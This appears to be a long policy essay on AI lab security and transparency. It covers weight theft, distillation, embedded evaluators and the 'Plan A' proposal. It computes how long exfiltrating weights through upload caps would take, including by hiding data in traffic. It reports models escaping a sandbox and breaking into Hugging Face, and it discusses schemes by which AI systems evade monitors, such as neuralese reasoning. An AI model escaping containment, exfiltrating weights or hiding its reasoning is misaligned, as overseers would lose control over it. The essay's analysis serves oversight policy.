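Aschenbrenner wanted them to protect two things. The first was model weights, because anyone who copies that file gets the result of all the money and work that went into the model. He thought the theft of 2024's models would matter little, but he feared that China would steal a model able to do AI research just as that model began to speed up its own development. China could then run copies of it, and any American lead would disappear.

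The second is algorithmic secrets, which he considered more urgent because researchers were already inventing the methods that later models would use. He thought these secrets could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. By comparison, he guessed that American limits on chip exports made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese companies. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), of Gladstone AI, reported that researchers at leading developers believed a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

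Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly for the same reason as Bostrom. He wrote that a leader one or two years ahead could take an extra six months for safety research at the critical time, while one only a month or two ahead would have no room for safety at all. But Bostrom was thinking of any careful developer, whereas Aschenbrenner was thinking of the United States, which he expected to be more cautious than China. A lead would allow the United States to pause, but it could just as well use the time to build something more powerful.

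Aschenbrenner finds a precedent for secrecy in nuclear physics. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded a furious Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the same property wrongly. Because Fermi's measurements were unpublished, the German project didn't catch the error and turned to heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner believes doomed it.

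Harris and Harris interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers and AI researchers, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. They argued that until those developers are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose", and faster American progress may help China as much as the United States. They wanted a government-backed project that would secure the research before building superintelligence. The project would also disrupt China's efforts, which they admitted could escalate the conflict.

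A former OpenAI researcher said the company had left two security flaws unfixed for months that together would have let someone reach its most valuable weights and copy them undetected. Former special forces soldiers who toured a data centre thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable the $2 billion site for six months or more. A developer in a race might then have to move its work to a less secure site, where the weights would be easier to steal.

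The claim that China is inside every company has weaker support, because it rests largely on the judgement of unnamed officials and a few public cases. The public edition also replaces many passages with asterisks, and their length doesn't indicate what was removed. Later reports do confirm that security is poor. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, notes that the start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. A state could presumably do more than a start-up.

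It is harder to tell how much China has gained by theft. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected American developers to be years ahead by default if they could protect their secrets, and to leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months if they didn't improve their security. As of late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best public American ones. Theft and good research may both be part of the reason. Harris and Harris credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with three simple techniques that made its use of compute more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published them.

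Chinese companies can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024. The six include DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. The agencies said that the companies sent millions of requests, often through resellers that hid their origin, and that this let them develop their own models faster and more cheaply.

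Guarding a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because customers can train other models on the answers they receive. The developer can block suspicious accounts, but it can prevent distillation completely only by not selling access to the model. A developer that takes the threat seriously therefore has a reason to keep its best models for internal use, which also hides them from the public.

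### The price of tighter security

Security strong enough to stop a determined state would change how AI companies work. Aschenbrenner wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks, researchers working in sealed rooms, and constant monitoring of staff. He thought only a government could provide this. A leader of the SL5 Task Force said in a talk titled *Security* that the group, about 40 people from across the industry, was trying to make the highest level of protection achievable for American developers within three years. A former Israeli intelligence officer told Harris and Harris that reaching this level would be "really hard".

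Strict security measures slow research down. Aschenbrenner argued that the US would still do better to work at 90% of full speed and keep its lead than to lose it because China has stolen everything. In his view, the problem is competition, since a company that accepts a 10% slowdown alone falls behind its American rivals. A rule that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that state-proof security would also slow safety research a lot. If safety work that now takes six months took nine under such security, a developer would need a longer lead to finish it. Whether security preserves more lead time than it uses up is an open question, and the answer depends on how likely theft is without it.

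A more radical objection is that better security encourages racing by making winning more valuable. Jordan points out in *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one. The logic is sound at the extreme, but experience suggests that the effect is small at present levels of security. Companies that many security experts believe China has already penetrated still expected to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure in 2025.

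### Who cannot see a secret project

The main objection to guarding technical knowledge is that secrecy also excludes people who might notice a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, makes this objection in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), published by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He once shared Bostrom's view that openness would produce a race won by whoever cut the most corners, but he has changed his mind.

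Kokotajlo estimated that a new capability typically existed inside a company for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to hide their system for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and a government shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo expected AI developers to face equally serious questions with "fewer calculations and more speculation". Bostrom's point about self-deception applies here, since such a project would let in hardly anyone who could correct its mistakes.

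Kokotajlo also thinks such secrecy fails against the rivals it is meant to stop. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from Soviet spies. He expects China to learn what American developers are doing, and to race as hard as it can, whether or not those developers announce their progress. Aschenbrenner's history of the bomb and Kokotajlo's are both accurate. Szilard kept a single measurement from an enemy for long enough to matter, and the much larger Manhattan Project later failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, then an ally. By Aschenbrenner's own account, thousands of people across the leading developers had access to the most important secrets in 2024, so these companies look more like the Manhattan Project.

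Kokotajlo's argument is stronger against hiding capabilities than against hiding algorithms. An announcement would do little to motivate a rival that is already racing as hard as it can, but better methods would still speed it up. Kokotajlo would let the public know what the latest systems can do and criticise the people in charge, let scientists study the systems, and keep the weights out of terrorists' hands. He does not propose giving rivals the methods. His position is close to Bostrom's, except that Kokotajlo has decided in favour of disclosing capabilities.

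He is also wary of relying on a late pause, the option Bostrom most wanted to protect. *AI 2027*, a scenario his group published, has an ending in which the developers stop at the last minute to make their AI safe. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called this a "terrifying path" and said it was not one to aim for.

Supporters of secrecy accept part of the objection, that the government may know too little about AI labs' work. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who told them that "the government doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". They say China may at times know more than the US government about OpenAI's latest work, because American agencies cannot legally spy on American companies. By their account, some companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear and try to stop researchers from talking to the government. They want those researchers to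 be able to contact officials directly, to be required to report problems, and to be protected if they do.

But they treat the public differently. They say the United States should commit to as much transparency and democratic oversight as it can. Yet they also want the project's data centres in remote places, partly because local records and freedom-of-information requests, which journalists and citizens use to check on governments, could reveal details that matter for security. They also recognise that security would leave a small group in control of an extremely powerful technology, and they list questions they cannot yet answer about how to restrain that group.

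*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that staff on a project of this kind report to those in charge at regular intervals, whenever training passes a set amount of compute, and whenever they detect a worrying capability. Staff would have formal ways to dissent, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. These rules would help if bad news was otherwise not reaching those in charge. They would help less if everyone with access shared the same mistaken belief, and outsiders could not tell whether the project was following the rules.

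Kokotajlo suggests that developers give at least ten thousand independent researchers monitored access to every model they use internally, and publish their reasons for thinking each one safe. He estimates that this would put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into checking those reasons. The proposal would also create ten thousand new accounts through which someone could distill an unreleased model. The added risk is slight for a model already on sale to millions of customers, but it could be large for one that a developer has kept internal, which is the kind outsiders know least about.

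## The case for giving governments and auditors a view inside

A company can keep its code and weights secret and still let selected outsiders inspect its work. Many policy researchers want companies to allow such inspections, or governments to require them. They accept much of the case for guarding technical knowledge, but they think officials cannot respond sensibly to advanced AI without information that only its developers have.

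### Facts that only developers have

Bostrom recognised that a government cannot time an intervention unless it knows what each project can do. Similarly, a legislature that wants engineers to review AI-written training code cannot set a sensible minimum without knowing how much they review now. Emergency planners need even more notice. If a model can help someone design a dangerous virus, a health ministry that learns this only on the day of release has lost months of preparation time.

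Companies learn all these things first and gain little by volunteering them. Customers want to know whether a product works, and seldom ask what a different, unreleased model is doing in the lab. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100. It covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five placed in the middle. Wan suggests that major companies want to avoid particularly low rankings but lack incentives to be highly transparent. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored above average, so customers may apply some pressure. Even so, developers disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and what happened once people started using their models.

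### From public benchmarks to company records

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early version of the argument. Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Clark, who worked at Anthropic, pointed out that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments unprepared, although researchers had been developing the technology for more than a decade. They argued that calling in experts each time was too slow, and that governments should track AI as routinely as they track inflation.

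Whittlestone and Clark used facial recognition as an example. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems, including IBM's and Microsoft's, worked less consistently for people of some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, because a trend can matter more than a single result. For example, if AI tools for attacking computers were advancing much faster than tools for defending them, a government could put money into defence.

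In a footnote, they ruled out "privileged access" to corporate information and said officials would test what an ordinary customer could buy. That made sense when researchers published most of the important work, but it fails for models that nobody can buy, which by late 2026 include the most capable ones.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such monitoring, new AI products would keep surprising policymakers, who would then write hurried and badly informed laws. They also expected companies to pay for measurement schemes that suited their own interests. Governments have since done part of what Whittlestone and Clark asked. Britain's AI Security Institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, from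 the nonprofit GovAI, went further than Whittlestone and Clark. It suggested a voluntary pilot in which developers would give a British government office information that customers did not have, starting before deployment, about how capable certain new models were and how much compute they needed.

### What the California group would publish

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives three reasons why governments in particular need information from developers. Governments buy AI systems and should check what they are buying. They also write rules, so they need to know which risks companies already handle adequately. Finally, they can target their limited enforcement resources better if they know how each company behaves.

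Among its examples from older industries, the group cited ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. The group did not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but it concluded that officials should use companies' expertise and have someone independent check it, an approach it called "trust but verify". The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because university scientists could study the climate without an oil company's help and reached similar results, whereas nobody outside an AI company can study a model that the company keeps to itself.

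The group preferred that companies publish information when doing so would do little harm. Companies can publish whatever their competitors already know. They can describe a risk in general terms, but should report a specific security flaw first to the people who can fix it. Commercially sensitive details can go to the government alone, if it can keep them secure. The group believed that companies disclosed so little in 2025 that they could reveal more without giving up much security or competitive advantage. That argument is convincing for safety policies and incident procedures, but less so for the abilities of unreleased models, because even a general announcement might make a rival hurry.

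The group also wanted information from people whom companies do not control. Companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that independent safety researchers want to run, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for legal protection for this work. Employees need protection too, because many whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and a company that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

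### Why release is too late

In April 2025 a team at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that policymakers were paying too little attention to internal deployment. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and kept it from the public until early 2024.

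Once a company releases a product, users report problems, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper note that an internal system produces no such signals. They describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know what to demand, but can get that information only by demanding it. One bill in the US Congress, for example, would let officials request a company's code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Regulators in some other industries avoid this problem by starting earlier. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

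Faster progress would make delays in oversight more serious. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a developer can get the same result a year later with a third of the compute. They imagine an internal AI system that raises the yearly improvement to nine times, which would fit two years of progress into one. A quarterly report to the government would then cover as much progress as a half-yearly report did before. Because the gains come from software, the company might not need to build new data centres that outsiders could notice.

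Stix and colleagues feared that an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals could use its role in research to acquire compute and shape its successors. They also feared that a few people at an AI company could use its system to gain power, perhaps even over an elected government, before anyone else knew what the system could do.

They acknowledged in 2025 that they had little evidence about companies' internal practices, but more has come out since. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If the models had harmed only OpenAI, by corrupting its research, outsiders might never have noticed.

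Under the "targeted transparency" that Stix and colleagues proposed, government agencies would receive a description of the system, the rules on who may use it and, in some cases, a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company and the government would also agree on an emergency plan, and in high-stakes cases officials might be able to veto a decision. In return, a government could offer companies benefits such as secure energy supplies or help with protecting their data centres. The public would get only an outline of the company's safety procedures, since more detail might encourage rivals to race. The California group, which was thinking mostly about released models, wanted to tell the public much more.

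### Four kinds of disclosure

It was still unclear exactly what companies should report about their internal models. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to settle this with their four categories of disclosure and weighed the benefits and risks of each.

A company's report on capabilities would include its internal models' scores on tests of AI research skills and explain how those models relate to the ones it sells. A sudden jump in scores would be a warning to outsiders that progress was speeding up. But competitors could also learn about a new model from the report well before its release. A company could reduce this risk by informing regulators at once and everyone else after a delay.

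Answers to questions about usage help outsiders judge how much damage a mistake could do. If a model changes training code for days without supervision, an error could spread into the next model before anyone notices. The answers might also show a competitor where AI has become useful in the training process, so Charnock and colleagues would publish only the general types of task and give the details to trusted reviewers.

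Disclosing safety mitigations, such as monitoring software and the results of attempts to defeat it, lets other experts look for weaknesses. British and American government testers found several when Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions of their filters. But an attacker, or a misaligned model that came across the same information, could also exploit it. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that a company can usually describe openly the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, but should show fewer people the specific safeguards that catch violations.

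Knowing roughly how many employees have access to internal models helps outsiders judge whether a small group controls a powerful system. But a company that has to publish its findings about itself may stop looking closely so that it has nothing unfavourable to disclose.

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Charnock and colleagues admit that a company could understate its risks and that outsiders would find this hard to check. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold them to what they wrote. This threat deters a company only if it expects the deception to be discovered.

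### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator inside the company could compare such a report with the systems it describes. Most evaluators have instead tested models from outside, shortly before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often have limited access, information and time. Companies also largely decide when to involve them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) outlines how its member companies use such assessments "where appropriate".

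*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. GovAI published the proposal in September 2026, after METR had piloted the idea at Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised them ongoing access.

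Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended. They could attack the monitoring software, interview the people who run it, and check those people's accounts against the incident logs. If evaluators asked for more access, the company would either grant it or explain why not. They would examine at least how the company monitors its AI agents, what it lets those agents do, and whether its models stay aligned. To check alignment, they would test versions saved during training, because a model can scheme visibly halfway through training and show no sign of it at the end.

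Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously. The auditor at the invented company Larkfield was there for three weeks and could not know whether an engineer changed the monitoring software in the fourth. Staff can also prepare for a scheduled visit. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a slaughterhouse cannot operate without a federal inspector present. Where there are too few AI evaluators for a continuous presence, periodic reviews and investigations after serious incidents would be enough for now.

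At least once a quarter, the evaluators would publish a detailed report with their evidence. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that only made it look bad, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. The company would publish its response to each recommendation. The paper considers an exit clause that would let a company block the findings altogether. Such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but readers would see mostly the favourable reviews.

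Evaluators would take their findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. Charnock, Williams and colleagues leave reporting to the government for a later stage, because companies might refuse a voluntary review if its findings could go to a regulator. This is an awkward gap in a position that rests on what governments need to know. Until government reporting is added, officials would hear about an urgent problem from the next public report, a whistleblower or the company itself.

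### Evaluators captured by their hosts

An evaluator who spends years in a company's offices may come to see things as its staff do or hope for a job there, and her organisation may depend on the company for future work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before they join a company they have reviewed, and having colleagues who work elsewhere check their findings. They would also rule out payments that depend on the result. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised.

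These measures have drawbacks. Rotating evaluators loses the knowledge of a company's systems that is the main advantage of keeping them in place, and long waiting periods would put people off a job that few are qualified to do. The measures also leave companies in control of access. As long as the reviews are voluntary, a company can choose its evaluators and decline to renew the arrangement, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives of monitoring and own the core infrastructure, even if contractors did some of the work. A law that guaranteed embedded evaluators access would follow the same principle.

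### Leaks

Evaluators on site will overhear conversations and see things unrelated to their work. Companies can give them company laptops, escort them and screen their notes. On-site testing with these controls may be safer than remote testing, which often requires login details that a thief could steal over the internet. But the controls protect files better than ideas. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert can explain a valuable insight to another in ten minutes. If so, an evaluator could remember it and repeat it elsewhere. Charnock, Williams and colleagues reply that a waiting period before joining a competitor could make evaluators less of a risk than employees, who may be free to join one directly. The comparison is fair, but evaluators still add to the risk that employees already pose.

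Courts can also force companies to disclose information. A US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company might reasonably fear having to disclose an evaluator's notes in the same way, and so put less in writing.

Sharing information with a government further increases the risk of theft. The California group made sharing trade secrets with officials conditional on the government keeping them secure. An agency that held detailed accounts of every leading developer's safeguards would be an attractive target, since a spy could get from one break-in what would otherwise take several. Agencies could limit the damage by reading the most sensitive documents at the companies' offices and keeping only their own conclusions.

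### Cost to small companies

A large developer can spare lawyers and engineers to deal with inspectors, but a start-up may not be able to. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the costs of reporting, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a procedure. They expect later reports to reuse material the company already has. That holds for companies that already publish detailed reports on their models, but a small company that doesn't would have to produce that material first.

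The usual solution is a threshold. American bank regulators keep a continuous presence only at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and an AI regulator could likewise exempt companies that use less than a certain amount of compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds imperfect but necessary and recommends revising them over time. But developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of performance, so a small company could eventually build something dangerous without reaching a fixed threshold. If the government keeps lowering the threshold in response, more small companies will have to pay for oversight.

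At present, companies that volunteer to be evaluated risk bad publicity and lawsuits over the problems evaluators find, while companies that refuse avoid both. A law requiring all large developers to accept evaluators would remove that disadvantage, though this would first require training many more evaluators.

### Knowledge in a few hands

Restricted disclosure also creates a small group that knows far more than everyone else. Under Apollo's proposal, the group would be cleared company staff, an oversight board and a few government agencies. Stix and colleagues wanted to prevent a handful of people at a company from gaining power unseen. But an official who learns early what an AI system can do might want to use it rather than restrain it, and a veto over the company's plans would give that official leverage. Kokotajlo's complaint that secret projects have too few people who can catch a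 mistake also applies.

A government could spread the knowledge by briefing legislators from several parties as well as the executive branch. Public reports from evaluators who control their own text would also help, as would whistleblower protections for officials and evaluators. But every additional recipient could leak what they learn, so a government has to weigh the risk of leaks against the risk of leaving the knowledge with only a few people.

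A short public statement might reduce the first danger without adding much to the second. Suppose Larkfield had to announce only that an unreleased model was writing much of its training code. A rival could not copy the model from that statement, although the rival might speed up its own work. Voters and journalists would know that the model existed and could ask their government what it knew and what it planned to do.

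## The case for making nearly all AI research public

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo wanted the public to know what AI developers' latest systems could do, but he did not propose giving rivals the methods behind them. By July 2026 he and five co-authors had proposed doing so in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that describes how they think governments should handle the arrival of superintelligence. Under their proposal, which they call total research transparency, anyone could follow almost all the code, experiments and results of every frontier developer while the work was going on. The models' weights would stay locked in guarded data centres, where even the developers' own researchers could not look at them.

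Scott Alexander argued in 2015 that publishing AI research would let the most careless developer set the pace. He later wrote small parts of the Plan A scenario and recommended it in *Introducing Plan A*. Under Plan A, the careless developer still gets everyone's discoveries, but a treaty is supposed to keep that developer from getting enough chips to use those discoveries.

### The deal with China

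The proposal forecasts superintelligence in about 2030 if governments do nothing, and aims to delay it to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up its advice as slowing everything down. The proposal argues that the United States is unlikely to slow down alone, because officials would fear that China would carry on and overtake it. It therefore calls for the two governments to make a deal that works even if each is trying to cheat.

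Alexander explains it in three steps. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could order them to supply only licensed customers. The governments would then trace the chips already sold, and could find an estimated 98.5% of them. Finally, they would move these chips into licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors could enter.

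Today's companies would keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and spend years using those models for safety research before going further.

The countries would also have to decide which kinds of research to allow. Plan A proposes that they first agree to "let each other see all the AI research", then discuss a ban if one country dislikes what it sees. They could do all this in private, but Plan A calls for everyone else to see the research too. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo listed total research transparency as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

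### Research campuses and their databases

Plan A separates the data centres that run finished models from those that develop new ones. The first kind, inference data centres, would serve chatbots and most other AI products. Anyone could send requests to these centres, but only verified answers from approved models could leave them.

The second kind would stand together on research campuses. Companies would still own and operate them, while American and Chinese auditors made sure that each company logged its work. The logs would go into two databases on the campus. An opaque database, which no human could read, would hold the weights, the models' internal activity, some training data and some technical settings. The other, which researchers on the campus could read directly, would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out as they work.

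Everyone else would use a third database, which is public and records whatever enters or leaves the campus. A teacher in Peru could ask an AI to read the internal records and write a short report on one line of research, and anyone could then read the report.

Anyone could also rent computing power on a campus to run experiments, with the same access as a company's own researchers. They could watch a model's error rate fall during training, or test versions saved along the way.

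Under these rules Larkfield, the invented company, could hide very little. The public would see its training code, its incidents and four months of work by the unannounced model, and a sceptical academic could rent time on the campus to test the model. The public would not see the weights, and Larkfield's own engineers would no longer be able to see them either.

Models that do AI research would run only on the campuses. The inference data centres would keep logs of other dangerous work, such as building robots or chip factories, or research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry these logs to the campuses by hand for safety researchers to study. A chatbot could run without recording its conversations if its model was behind the frontier.

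### How long a theft would take

A limit on outgoing data is meant to let ideas out while keeping model weights in. Only about one megabyte a second could leave the research data centres, and users would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction. A megabyte holds roughly 170,000 words of plain text, so the description of a new algorithm would get out in a fraction of a second. A frontier model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, according to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, which also notes that Anthropic already uses bandwidth limits as part of its security.

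Alexander writes that stealing the weights over the network "would take decades". At one megabyte a second, that is wrong for a model of today's size if a thief can use the whole connection. A terabyte would take just under 12 days, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about a month at one byte per parameter.

Neither Alexander's estimate nor the description of the cap includes a model size. The estimate makes more sense if a thief can use only a small part of the connection. This is probably the case, because the system would copy all outgoing data to the public database, so a thief would have to hide the weights inside innocent-looking text or code. The time needed is then the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection and by the share of traffic that carries stolen data.

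| Size of the weights | Thief uses the whole connection | Thief hides data in 1% of the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 12 days | 3 years |
| 2.8 terabytes (Kimi K3.1 Pro at one byte per parameter) | 32 days | 9 years |
| 10 terabytes | 116 days | 32 years |

The 1% is only an illustration, but Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, had already argued that the share would be small. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which he wrote for Redwood Research in 2024, points out that readers would notice if a model's answers became strange because someone was hiding data in them. Defenders could also keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would be hard to fit together. Even so, Greenblatt thought there was only about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop every thief who stayed outside the building,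 and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

Stealing a model slowly is normally pointless, because the model is out of date before the thief has all of it. Plan A makes slow theft more worthwhile, since a model stolen during the long pause of the 2030s would still be close to the best in the world.

The cap also leaves a large gap. The inference data centres need copies of the weights, which would reach them over a fast connection, and they send answers to the whole world. Security there depends on checking that everything they send out is really a model's answer. MIRI describes one way to do this, in which inspectors log requests and answers, rerun the requests on separate machines and compare the results.

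A thief could also carry the weights out on a memory card, which can hold a terabyte. Alexander mentions searching everyone who enters or leaves, and having AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. For a model like Kimi, the cap alone guarantees about a month.

### The alternatives to full publication

Total research transparency can be compared with three other arrangements: filtered transparency, algorithmic security and a shutdown. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work on a guarded site alongside American and Chinese auditors, who would write reports for the outside world with some passages removed. Researchers could go home at night and would take what they remembered with them. Algorithmic security would prevent such leaks by keeping researchers and auditors on the site, with no way to send information out. A shutdown would ban all AI research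 that needs large amounts of compute.

| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can follow the research | Everyone | People on site, plus readers of redacted reports | Only people on site | No large-scale research to follow |
| New models | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Public debate about safety cases | Well informed | Depends on the redactions | Uninformed | No new safety cases |
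| Algorithms safe from foreign states | No | Partly | Perhaps | No new algorithms |
| Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | About 67% | About 47% | About 14% | No estimate |

The percentages are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts and would like experts to make better estimates. The figure for total research transparency is below 100% partly because some progress consists of enormous datasets, which could stay in the opaque database.

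If the guesses are about right, filtering would deprive the public of most of the research but reduce the leak only from 67% to 47%, because people can memorise an algorithm. To keep most algorithms from leaking, a government would have to confine its researchers, perhaps for years.

The choice between these arrangements depends on whether covert projects or bad regulation is the greater danger. More openness lets covert projects copy the algorithms, but it also lets more people criticise the rules. The case for openness rests on the view that bad regulation is the greater danger. Under the less open arrangements, a small group of officials would decide which research was too dangerous, and the experts with the latest information would mostly work for the companies being regulated. Rival companies could check one another's work, but they would share an interest in light rules for the whole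 industry.

According to a comment on the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team's modelling gives a covert project about a 10% chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040. They put the chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly degrade by then at around 50%. The first figure supports their view that covert projects are the smaller worry. The second is harder to reconcile with full publication, since nobody can take back published algorithms after a deal collapses.

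### Sharing algorithms to end the race for them

The boldest claim in the case for openness is that publishing algorithms would remove the reason to race for them. Now, a company that finds a better algorithm can keep it secret and stay ahead of its competitors. If everyone saw the discovery at once, the company would gain little from making it, so it would have less reason to hurry or take risks.

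They illustrate this with the way current models reason. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so people and monitoring software can check it for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers instead, a method called "neuralese", might be more capable but would be much harder to monitor. Many researchers would regret a switch to neuralese, yet each company has a reason to work on it in case a competitor does so first. Under total research transparency, a company would see at once if anyone else was developing it. The company would also gain no lasting advantage from developing it, because its competitors would immediately have the same method.

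Under filtered transparency, the old incentive returns because a company could keep the method from its competitors. The company might even try to persuade government auditors that neuralese was safer than it looked.

Bostrom predicted nearly the opposite effect, that shared algorithms would narrow the gap between rivals and leave the leader less able to stop for safety. The predictions differ because Bostrom assumed the leader would pause voluntarily, which requires a lead. In Plan A, the treaty makes everyone pause together, so a small lead does no harm if the treaty holds.

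Critics have disputed the claim about incentives even assuming the treaty holds. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that a company still gains from being first with a new method, even if others can copy it. Another described a podcast whose host argued that many researchers want to publish and would work harder if they could. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, found the host's argument compelling and conceded that the "load-bearing part" of any slowdown in algorithmic progress had to come from regulation.

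The concession matters because publication also helps researchers build on one another's work. Google researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI and Anthropic used to build their models, and a third commenter argued that most progress in AI has come from sharing ideas this way. He wanted to penalize researchers who spread new methods, and thought this would slow the field far more than transparency would. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge risks, though he was open to them if there were political will and someone could reduce the drawbacks.

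Penalties would not solve the problem between the two governments either. Suppose inspectors from both countries learned of a method for building superintelligence with very few chips. Each government could then use the method in secret, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't using it, whether or not the public knew about the method.

Plan A does include other measures to slow algorithmic progress. Regulators would steer companies to improve their models mainly by adding compute, and to prefer improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks. They could also ban dangerous methods. Plan A accepts that if someone discovers a fundamentally better approach, covert projects will get it and nobody will be able to undo that.

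### What more readers could find

Publishing the research would also let far more people examine it. In 2026 only a small fraction of the people able to do alignment research can use the latest models and evidence. Plan A would open both to anyone, rather than just the ten thousand researchers in Kokotajlo's earlier proposal.

Publishing training logs would make it harder for a company to hide a forbidden training run. The company might learn what a few busy auditors tend to check, but it could not predict every analysis that thousands of outsiders might run. Researchers at rival companies would be best placed to notice a violation, and they would have a commercial reason to complain about it.

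Most proposals for limited disclosure, including *AI Behind Closed Doors*, require someone to decide beforehand what developers should report. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that outsiders can't say in advance which facts will matter, because the science of AI alignment is too young. When METR prepared its *Frontier Risk Report*, it had to show that each question had a clear connection to risk. It could ask about a known worry such as neuralese, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything odd. For months only a small group at METR could discuss the answers, and new considerations came up once they could talk to more of their peers.

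Embedded assessments, which Cotra supports, would solve part of this problem, because an evaluator on site can investigate unexpected findings. But the evaluator still cannot show those findings to outsiders who might understand them better. Total research transparency would allow that from the first day. Cotra also thinks it would make rules easier to write, because they would not have to cover every special case if anyone could see that a company was violating their spirit.

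The authors also expect publication to protect people from "secret loyalties", their term for hidden training that makes an AI serve its maker, or some official, against the interests of its users. They believe the threat would practically disappear because the public could follow each step of training.

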